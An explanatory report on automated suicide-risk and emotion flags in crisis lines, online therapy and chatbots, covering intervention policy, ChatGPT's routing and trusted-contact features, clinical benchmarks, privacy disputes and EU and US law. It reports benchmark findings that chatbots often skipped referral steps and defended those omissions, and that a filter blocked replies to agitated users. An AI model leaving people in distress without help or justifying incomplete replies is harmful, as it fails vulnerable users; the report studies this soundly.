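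The Lifeline answers its critics in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) with three reasons for acting without consent. People who are suicidal are usually ambivalent about dying, and calling a suicide prevention service suggests that part of them wants to live. Extreme distress narrows their thinking so that they can't see other options. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgment further.

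The reply concedes that contact with police can be traumatic and even fatal, that the harm falls unequally, that hospital bills can worsen the money troubles behind some crises, and that a forced intervention can deter people from seeking help again. It also calls the efficacy of a police response "questionable". Centers must now teach their counselors about these dangers and look for alternatives before calling 911. Critics doubt that this changes much. The 2022 revision dropped the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of conventional psychiatry, that "in a functional way, it is not that different". The wording supports her, since it keeps the duty to act without consent.

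The Lifeline's argument is strongest when an attempt is under way and the person is losing the ability to make decisions. It is weaker when the person is sober and coherent, has a plan and refuses help, because the responder is then overriding a decision based on a prediction. The second case seems more common. Of the 121 calls in the 2012 data in which emergency services went out without consent, 74 had no known attempt in progress.

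Ambivalence isn't always obvious either. Responders rated it moderate or strong in only a third of those imminent-risk calls and slight or absent in 45%, though some of those callers may have been more ambivalent than they sounded.

The centers mostly lack the follow-up information that would show whether emergency dispatches help. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) notes that they don't have data on the support callers later received or how they fared. It also cites a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than projected in the two and a half years after 988 began, with larger falls in the ten states that used it most. This result is encouraging for 988 as a whole, but around 98% of calls involve no dispatch, so it can't show whether dispatches save lives, do harm or make no difference.

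Both sides would rather send a mental health worker than a police officer. In 2024, 34 states said they had mobile crisis teams statewide, according to KFF. Elsewhere, the police may still be the least invasive option a responder can offer.

### What the policy asks of an automated flag

After a responder first judges a caller to be at imminent risk, the rest of the conversation can lower that risk. In the 2012 data, risk fell enough in 192 of 491 such calls that no rescue was needed, and responders handled another 86 without emergency services. They used emergency services for the remaining 213. A flag that matched the responders' first judgments perfectly and called for help immediately would have sent emergency services to all 491 callers.

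A real flag would do much worse. If each of the 1,160 flags in the earlier example triggered a dispatch, only 180 would go to people at imminent risk. If a responder first spoke to everyone flagged, recognized the false alarms, and handled the rest as responders did in 2012, there would be about 78 dispatches, 44 of them without consent. Real responders would misjudge some cases, and rates from phone calls may not hold for text. Even so, speaking to people first would prevent far more unwanted visits than any plausible improvement in the software.

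The Lifeline's reasons for acting without consent also apply poorly to flagged messages. Phoning a suicide prevention line suggests that part of the caller wants to be stopped, because they have reached out to people whose job is to keep them alive. That inference is much weaker for someone whose message to a therapist or a chatbot sets off a flag, since they may not have been seeking that kind of help.

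A flag would be more useful for finding emergencies that a responder has overlooked. In ten of the 33 monitored calls, the responder did nothing about an attempt that the person monitoring the call could hear. On a text line, software could look for plain statements that an attempt has begun and alert the supervisor if the responder hasn't reacted within a minute or two. This should be a risk flag, because the texter's emotional state would add little. The listeners had to discard many apparent attempts, so the supervisor should expect many doubtful alerts, but reading the last few messages would take very little time.

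The hardest case is a texter who is flagged and then stops replying, because the responder can no longer find out through conversation whether the flag is wrong. Under the Lifeline's definition, a responder's belief in imminent risk must rest on information gathered in the contact. If the texter has already described a plan and an intention to act tonight, the responder and supervisor can weigh that information. If they have only a high score and a few despairing lines, they have reason to keep writing, to phone if they have a number, and to look for a gentler way of checking on the person, but they haven't yet met the Lifeline's test for sending the police.

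## What an automated flag sets off in chatbots and online therapy

On a crisis line, a responder can keep writing to a flagged texter and ask a supervisor for advice. A general chatbot has no responder, and an online therapist may not open a message until the next morning. The company behind either service has to decide in advance what its flag will do. The options range from a change that users may not notice to police at the door:

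| What the flag triggers | Example | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply | ChatGPT | The user |
| A switch to a different model | ChatGPT | The user |
| A helpline number on the screen | ChatGPT, Claude | The user |
| Review by staff | Cerebral | A crisis specialist |
| A message to a chosen contact | ChatGPT | A friend or relative |
| A police visit | Sona | A clinician, then the police |

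Only the last three involve another human being. Even then, the person in danger may be hard to reach, as Sona's clinicians found.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a small classifier that scans conversations in the app for its chatbot, Claude. If it detects possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it shows a banner that points to local helplines. Showing the banner by mistake does little harm, but even when the flag is correct, it is still up to the user to contact a helpline. OpenAI has gone further with ChatGPT and has published more about the steps involved.

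### How ChatGPT changes its replies

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards for sensitive conversations.

The company had also begun sending some conversations to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when software detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, would replace the faster default. OpenAI said that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. That is a good reason to expect fewer harmful replies, but it doesn't show that a person in crisis gets better help.

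In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the switching in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. ChatGPT switched models for one message at a time and would name the active model if the user asked. Turley wrote that "sensitive and emotional topics" could trigger a switch, which makes this the closest of OpenAI's measures to an emotion flag. Switching models is a mild enough consequence for such a flag, but Turley was responding to strong reactions from users, so even a mild response can annoy people who are sad and in no danger.

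Judging messages one at a time can also miss danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In the company's tests, safe replies in cases of suicide or self-harm rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% rise could mean 20% to 30% or 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate one would act as a false alarm that carries over into the next conversation.

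### Telling someone the user has chosen

ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature, which began in May 2026, is the only one of these measures that tells somebody in the user's own life. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works like this:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings. That person must accept within a week.
2. Software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that signals a serious safety concern.
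3. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. Without this warning, nobody reviews the conversation and the contact hears nothing.
4. Trained reviewers read the conversation.
5. If they agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up. It includes no part of the chat.

At the third step, ChatGPT also encourages the user to contact the person directly and suggests how to begin. This resembles the first step of the 988 policy, seeking the cooperation of the person at risk. But unlike a 988 responder, the reviewers only read. OpenAI's description includes no step where they ask the user about a plan, so they can't ask what an ambiguous message meant.

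In its sample notification, OpenAI tells contacts to call local emergency services if they are worried about immediate safety. An untrained friend who hasn't seen the conversation may therefore have to make a decision that a crisis line gives to a responder and supervisor. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, though, the friend can phone the user or knock on their door. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

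Few users may know the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told a reporter, her editor or several other users about it. A producer then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When she asked about it, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

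The experts NPR interviewed saw some value in the idea. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, had held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure about people who had never told anyone about such thoughts. They often believe they are a burden on others, which gives them a reason not to name a contact.

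A death in 2025, before the feature existed, illustrates Lockman's concern. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who had discussed her suicidal thoughts with the chatbot for months. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. A trusted contact would have helped only if she had nominated one, and she had hidden the danger from the people she would most likely have chosen.

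Low uptake would leave most people in danger without a contact for ChatGPT to notify. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.5 million people. If 1% of those people have named a contact (an invented figure), OpenAI could notify someone for only 15,000 of them. Reading one conversation from each of those 15,000 people in a week would take 30 reviewers, each reading 500, even if the software raised no false alarms. Promoting the feature more widely would therefore require more reviewers.

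### Recognizing a crisis without completing the response

A chatbot can recognize that someone is suicidal and still do too little about it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on this. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. They also edited a checklist for each conversation, which might require the reply to acknowledge the danger, suggest a way to calm down or name the 988 Lifeline. Each model answered every conversation three times, and three language models judged the replies. The judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other.

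The best model met 88.4% of the checklist items, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The models' responses were rarely harmful or preachy. They scored much worse on steps to reduce the person's distress, where the median was 46%.

The figure that matters most for flags is 35.3%. In that share of the conversations where a model met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps for getting help. It would be easy to read this as a failure to refer a third of people anywhere, and Nix reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. But missing one required step is different from offering no help. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% offered some route to a human being. Applying the sample's results to all the recognized crises gives much smaller numbers:

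| Among conversations where the model recognized the crisis | Share |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one required step for getting help | 35.3% |
| Offered no route to human help in the final reply | about 6% |
| Offered no route adequate to the risk at any point | about 3% |
| Offered no route to human help at any point | about 2% |

A 2% failure rate is still serious for software that so many people confide in, but the remedy is different from what a 35% rate would require. Most of the incomplete replies needed to direct people to help more clearly, for example by naming a specific crisis service instead of only suggesting that they talk to someone.

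Recognition was also less reliable than the headline suggests. Models met every recognition requirement in 36,337 of about 53,500 attempts, or 68%. Some of the other 32% may not be real failures, because clinicians disagreed about recognition more than about anything else on the checklists. Some clinicians wanted the reply to name the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it.

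More sensitive detection wouldn't necessarily add the missing steps to a model's replies. Rein and colleagues showed models their own incomplete replies next to complete ones, without revealing the checklist, and asked which was better. The models mostly chose their own. When told which requirement was missing, they could usually identify the reply that met it. When the missing item was a source of help, the models argued in 39% of their explanations that leaving it out had been right. Developers may therefore have to specify what a reply must contain after a flag, since a model that recognizes the danger may still prefer a shorter or vaguer answer.

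Longer replies tended to score higher. The leading model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but few people in acute distress will want to read 747 words. Rein and Oathout work at Scale AI. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 and made the three top-scoring models. A second panel of judges that included no Meta model produced the same top five.

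### How far clinicians agree on a good response

These scores mean little if clinicians can't agree on what a chatbot should do. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians agree when rating conversations for another benchmark, VERA-MH. The team works at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH. Language models played users with varying levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot detected risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care.

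The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A software judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. Both figures are good, but in 27.5% of the clinicians' disagreements, one called the chatbot's behavior best practice and another said it had high potential for harm. They disagreed most about guiding people to care.

The software judge rated the chatbot much better at detecting risk than at acting on it. It found no conversation in which a failure to detect risk had high potential for harm. But in 45 of the 90 conversations, the chatbot failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in 50 it failed to guide the user properly to human care. The judge rated guidance somewhat more harshly than the clinicians did, so 50 may be too high.

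The 45 conversations parallel a finding from helplines, where listeners found that responders hadn't asked about suicide in about half of crisis calls. The two studies used different standards, and about one in seven of the clinicians' ratings described the simulated user as having no suicide risk. Still, failing to ask is harder to excuse in a chatbot than in a tired volunteer, because a chatbot can easily ask everyone who needs to be asked.

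GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, but in a later VERA-MH test cited by Rein and colleagues, none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care. GeekWire reports a similar pattern in a benchmark from Mpathic, a startup that stress-tests AI models. The models it tested often recognized distress, but their responses fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate.

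Models are still poor at detecting less obvious danger. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newer versions responded much better to people in obvious crisis. But Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most were too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) also found that models handled indirect signals poorly and relied on formulaic replies. A flag that works only when people state their intention plainly would miss many of those who most need human attention.

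### A filter that reacted to agitation

One result in DistressBench shows what can happen when a flag responds to the wrong signal. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of its attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked the answer. The blanks were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation:

| Type of conversation | Blank replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating distress or behavior | 39 of 114 | 34.2% |
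| Uncontrolled anger | 17 of 111 | 15.3% |
| Psychosis | 14 of 108 | 13.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1 of 120 | 0.8% |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 1 of 120 | 0.8% |

Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responded to agitation instead of danger, because it left agitated users without a reply but answered users who described a suicide plan. But when they sorted conversations by how far the user had progressed toward harm, the blank rate was higher at the planning stage (17.8%) than at the stage of having thoughts (2.4%). The filter may have reacted to other kinds of planning, such as angry users' plans, but not to conversations mainly about suicide planning.

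The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned blanks in only 1.7% of attempts. This raised its overall score, which hid a slight drop in the scores of its replies in conversations that both versions answered.

Whatever the cause, silence is a poor response to a flag. An agitated person who writes to the chatbot and gets no reply has been given no helpline number and no reason to try again. Agitation can be a sign of immediate danger, so a flag for it should lead to more contact.

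### A lawsuit over flagged messages

Many AI companies face lawsuits from the families of people who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, according to NPR. One case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. His parents, who sued OpenAI that August, allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

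The alleged flags and the repeated recommendations can both be true, because software can suggest a helpline 100 times without any human learning that a teenager is in danger. If the parents' numbers are right, detection was not the main problem, since a reviewer could have read the 23 highest-scoring messages in minutes. Doing this for every user would take much more work, but a service could prioritize people with a long series of high scores, which is stronger evidence than a single message.

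A week after the parents sued, OpenAI announced that it would notify parents when it detected acute distress on a teenager's linked account. The later tests of teen accounts showed that these alerts don't always reach parents.

### What flags do to the staff who read them

There is little direct evidence on the people who read suicide flags at chatbot companies or online clinics. The closest evidence comes from studies of clinicians who received other kinds of computer advice, and it shows that a flag's design can matter as much as its accuracy.

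Colin Walsh and colleagues ran a randomized trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Software estimated patients' suicide risk from their health records and alerted the doctor during the visit. Some doctors got a pop-up that interrupted their work, and others got only a notice in the patient's electronic chart. Doctors decided to screen for suicide risk after 42% of the pop-ups and 4% of the chart notices, which suggests that most staff will overlook a flag that is easy to miss.

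Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to dismiss alerts without reading them properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. At Cerebral, about two of every three alerts were right, and there were only about 25 a day, so the specialists had good reason to keep reading. A flag with 9% precision would give them about ten false alarms for every real crisis, and they would probably read each alert less carefully. The six people who set Cerebral's ratio of 20 false alarms to one miss might have chosen a different ratio after a month of handling that many false alarms.

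Staff can also trust the software too much. In an experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a computer's recommendation. The recommendations didn't make them more accurate overall, and wrong ones with a simple explanation made them less accurate. Choosing a drug is a different task from judging suicide risk, but seeing "94% risk" before opening a conversation may well change how a reviewer reads it. A service could reduce this effect by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment.

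Over-reliance may do the most harm to people whom the software never flags. Once a clinic has a detector, staff may leave unflagged messages until later because they assume the software has checked them. They may also notice fewer of its misses, which could make the flag look more accurate than it is. Cerebral's sensitivity of about 93% depended on staff having noticed 41 misses. If they had reported only 20, it would have appeared to be 96%. A service should therefore track how long unflagged messages wait before and after it introduces a flag.

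### Who receives the flag, and how soon

Helplines can tolerate a mediocre flag because a trained person responds to it, sometimes within seconds. Cerebral came fairly close to this, since its specialists usually assessed a flagged message within about ten minutes. An online therapy service that works this way can adopt many helpline practices, including the rule that someone should speak to the client before involving the police. The comparison fails if flags only join a therapist's unread messages, because they save no time until the therapist logs in.

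Help through ChatGPT's trusted contact is less direct. OpenAI aims to complete its review in under an hour, and the contact then has to see the notification and reach the user. The veteran in the mishandled text conversation died 38 minutes after last replying to the crisis line. A 50-minute review would meet OpenAI's target and still come too late for someone in that position. Notifying a contact could help someone who is in danger for days or weeks, which is a reasonable aim, but helplines' record with imminent risk is weak evidence that it will work in an emergency.

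For everyone without a contact, the chatbot usually just shows a helpline number, which works only if the helplines have enough responders. Between its launch and March 2026, 988 averaged roughly 80,000 calls a week. Each week, 1.5 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and if a tenth of them phoned a helpline, that would be 150,000 calls. Only some of those calls would go to 988, because the users are spread around the world. But the estimate leaves out users the software flagged by mistake, and a chatbot that got better at persuading people to call could lengthen the queues that helplines already have to sort.

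## Consent, privacy and legal duties when software reads emotion

A person who texts a crisis line more or less asks the responder to judge whether they are suicidal, because finding out how much danger they are in is part of the responder's job. A client who writes to an online therapist expects the therapist to read the message, but may not know that software will read it first and infer how they feel. Few people open ChatGPT to have someone make that judgment, and chatbot users may not expect anyone to read their messages at all.

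Asking a crisis line for help doesn't mean agreeing to everything the service might do. A texter may still object if software ranks them, a company studies their words, or police arrive without their consent. Samaritans in 2014 and Crisis Text Line in 2022 both learned this through public objections.

### Samaritans Radar

On October 29, 2014, Samaritans launched Radar, a free app for Twitter. People who signed up got an email when someone they followed tweeted certain words or phrases. The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) presented it as a second chance to notice a friend's call for help. The friends hadn't signed up, and nobody told them that Radar was scanning their tweets.

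Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after its launch, and closed it permanently the following March. Civil Society's *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted* reports that more than 1,200 people signed a petition against the app. According to Samaritans, critics objected that the people it monitored had never consented and that bullies could use the alerts as easily as friends could. They also feared that people who were struggling would start to censor their tweets. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that some users mocked the app's false alarms.

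Information Rights and Wrongs' *So farewell then #samaritansradar…* (2014) argues that Radar did much more than search public tweets. It monitored people, picked out their worrying tweets and sent them to somebody else, all without the writer's knowledge. This is a convincing answer to the defense that any follower could have read the tweets anyway, because an email that singles out a sad tweet also tells the recipient that the writer may be in trouble. Samaritans argued that data-protection law probably allowed this because lives were at stake, but that argument is much weaker for people whom the keywords flagged by mistake.

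People could opt out of Radar by sending the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they knew it existed. Only the followers who received the alerts had agreed to take part, and they faced the least risk. ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature avoids this mistake because the user chooses the contact.

Both sides worried about silencing people. Joe Ferns, a director at Samaritans, said at the launch that ignoring people who look for help online could drive these discussions underground. Critics thought Radar itself would drive them underground. Neither side seems to have had any measurements, and nine days left little time to collect them.

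### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The dispute over Crisis Text Line was about how it used conversations after they ended. It had shared anonymized data from them with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that used the data to develop software for customer-service agents. The software helps agents understand sentiment in chats, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the partnership included financial support and part ownership of Loris. Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later.

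The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line responds to scrutiny over sharing data with for-profit* reports that the helpline sent texters a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure, to which they formally agreed. Someone thinking about suicide has good reason to skip a disclosure that long and get on with the conversation. If they do, the service has a record of consent from a person who may not know what they agreed to.

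Crisis Text Line stressed that it had removed identifying details, but Silicon Republic notes that researchers have sometimes traced anonymized records back to individuals. EPIC considers commercial use of these messages wrong however well the data are scrubbed. An earlier program had shared data with researchers, and Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say* describes an ethics committee to evaluate applicants and an option for texters to keep their data out. Suicide research is also much closer than customer service to what texters came for.

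In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd writes that the board came to agree with critics that sharing the data was wrong. The helpline asked Loris to delete the data it had received and said Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020, according to a statement quoted in *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff*. But deleting conversations doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so texters need a chance to refuse before training starts.

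An automated flag raises the same problem, because developers usually train it on past conversations. A texter might accept software reading their message to decide how soon they get an answer. They might also let the helpline use the conversation to improve its flag for later texters, though it should make refusing easy. Agreeing to either use doesn't mean agreeing to let another company build a product from the conversation, so the helpline should ask about that separately, preferably after the crisis has passed.

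### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

European law has specific rules for software that reads emotion, but most of them don't apply to typed words. The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Biometric data describe a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of typing.

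The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat software that infers emotion from keystrokes as using biometric data, but not software that infers it from the content of a text. Their example of inference from content is a tool that judges the tone of an article, which is very different from a suicidal person's message. But the guidelines also exclude, in general terms, any inference of emotion that doesn't use biometric data.

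| What the software uses | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The words a texter types | No |
| The rhythm of their typing | Yes |
| A caller's voice | Yes |
| A written transcript of the call | Probably not, if the software uses only the words |

The definition covers intentions as well as emotions, so software that infers suicidal intent from a caller's voice would count whether its developer calls it an emotion flag or a risk flag. The law's distinction between voice and text also has little to do with which signal works best. In Chiba and colleagues' hotline tests, words were a better guide than standard voice measurements. The concerns about emotion inference set out in the Act, including differences in how people express feelings, apply to writing as well.

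Three sets of rules follow for systems that do meet the definition:

- **Work and education.** The Act has banned emotion recognition there since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the exception narrowly, and says that it doesn't cover software meant to detect depression in employees or students. Volunteers count as workers, so a helpline generally can't use voice software to track its responders' emotions. Voice monitors that analyze emergency calls fall outside the ban, but a service that uses one must make sure it doesn't harm staff.
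- **Telling people.** Since August 2, 2026, organizations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. European Commission (2026) guidance on transparency puts the deadline at the first exposure, and includes children and recordings that software analyzes later.
- **High-risk systems.** Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027.

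The Commission approved the content of the transparency guidance on July 20, 2026, but said the guidance would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. The duty comes from the Act and doesn't depend on that adoption, so a hotline in the EU that reads emotion from callers' voices must already tell them it does so. A text line that infers emotion from typed words has no such duty under this rule, although data-protection law still applies to it.

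An emotion flag that uses only text, and so avoids biometric data, could still be high-risk if it is used for triage. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a draft which says that "emergency healthcare patient triage systems may qualify". It isn't clear whether a crisis line's queue counts as emergency healthcare.

### What American states require of chatbots

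American states have mostly regulated chatbots that people may treat as companions. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the laws in California, Oregon and Washington, and New York has a similar one:

| Law | In force from | Duty toward suicidal users | What the operator must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 5, 2025 | Make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to crisis services | No referral count |
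| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Keep a safety protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts | The protocol, plus a yearly count of referrals to the state from July 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Use "reasonable methods" to identify suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders, and refer the user | The protocol and a yearly count of referrals |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts or intent, refer the user, and do more if they keep expressing them | The protocol and a yearly count of referrals |

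The three West Coast laws define a companion by how it behaves, and Gluck notes that the wording in California and Washington may also cover general-purpose assistants. But all of these laws concern conversations with software, so they don't cover a crisis line that ranks texters for human responders, or a detector like Cerebral's that scans messages sent to a human care team. Oregon's law mentions "algorithms that recognize emotion from input" only to help define an AI companion, and it doesn't require the input to be biometric. The duties Gluck lists don't include telling users that software is inferring their emotions.

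None of the four laws sets a maximum error rate. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that New York's law (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what is "reasonable" beyond a referral. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name one. Established questionnaires such as the Columbia scale use direct questions, so the evidence for them doesn't automatically apply to a flag that infers suicidal thoughts from passing remarks.

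The referral counts won't reveal the error rate either. Suppose two chatbots each have 15,000 users a year who express suicidal thoughts, and each reports 20,000 referrals, one per person:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| False alarms | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Referrals in the report | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Chatbot A finds 93% of these users and Chatbot B finds 33%, but both would report the same number. Real counts will be even harder to interpret because the laws require counts of referrals, not people. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which could appear in such a report as more than 100 referrals.

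An earlier version of California's SB 243, which the State Assembly analyzed, would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits, but the law that passed includes neither requirement. The audits would have been especially useful if they had included a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The penalties also encourage operators to refer too many users rather than too few. Mitrani reports in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. In California, people harmed by a violation of the state's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An operator that fails to refer a suicidal user risks both, but these laws set no specific penalty for showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it. That may be sensible for a measure as mild as a banner.

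California's next step is less sensible. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed another chatbot law, SB 1119, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. Some teenagers will be safer because a parent finds out. But a teenager can't choose who gets the alert, and for some the parent is part of the problem. An operator that mainly fears being sued for not alerting parents has a reason to set a low threshold, and the resulting false alarms could do real damage at home.

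### What the device regulator has said

In the United States, the FDA could demand evidence of accuracy before a company sells flagging software. Whether it does depends largely on what the company says the software is for and who will use it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. A flag that highlights the alarming sentence comes closer to meeting that condition than one that displays only "94% risk". The exemption doesn't cover software that gives medical advice directly to patients.

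When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not authorized any. It doesn't appear to have set a minimum sensitivity or specificity for software that detects suicidal thoughts. A company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant may never have to submit its suicide-risk flag for review.

### What to tell users before switching on a flag

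Legal duties leave large gaps, so a service has to decide for itself what to tell people. Before they write anything sensitive, users should know:

- that software reads their messages, and whether it looks for emotions, signs of suicide risk or both
- what a flag can lead to, from an earlier reply to a call to the police
- who will read a flagged message and how soon, including the hours when nobody will
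- whether the service will use the conversation to train software or share it with anyone
- how to refuse, and what help they would lose by refusing

A therapy client who learns that software checks every message may assume that somebody is watching at 2 a.m. If the crisis team goes home at 10 p.m., the notice has to give the team's hours and a number to call outside them.

A consent notice can be much shorter than 50 paragraphs. *Mental health helpline ends data* (2022) reports that, after the Loris dispute, Crisis Text Line accepted that people in crisis should find it "clear and easy" to understand what they are agreeing to. A text line could begin with, for example: "Software helps decide who we answer first, based on what you write. A person will read your messages and reply." That fits in a 160-character text, which can link to the rest of the notice.

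The main objection to such notices is that they will make people hide how much danger they are in. This worry is serious because fear of hospitalization and the police already discourages some people from being open. If a notice led one in ten people at risk to write nothing revealing, a flag with 95% sensitivity would find only about 86% of all those at risk. The people who held back might also tell a human less, which would be worse than evading the software.

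But secrecy keeps people talking only until they find out about the software, and Radar's critics found out within days. After that, even people the software would never have flagged may become guarded, including with services that don't use such software. Secrecy also denies a choice to the people with the most reason to want one, such as those who have had a bad experience with the police.

The effect probably depends on what the flag triggers. People who learn that plain words will get them a faster answer have a reason to write plainly, and a few may exaggerate, but they have a reason to be careful if they learn that the same words could bring the police. A notice can reduce that fear if it truthfully explains that a person will talk to them first and that the police are a last resort.

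A service could test whether the wording of its notice affects disclosure by giving new users one of several accurate notices at random, then asking all of them the same direct question about suicide. If fewer people disclose suicidal thoughts after reading a notice that mentions the police, the service should look for a gentler response to its flags before it considers removing that mention.
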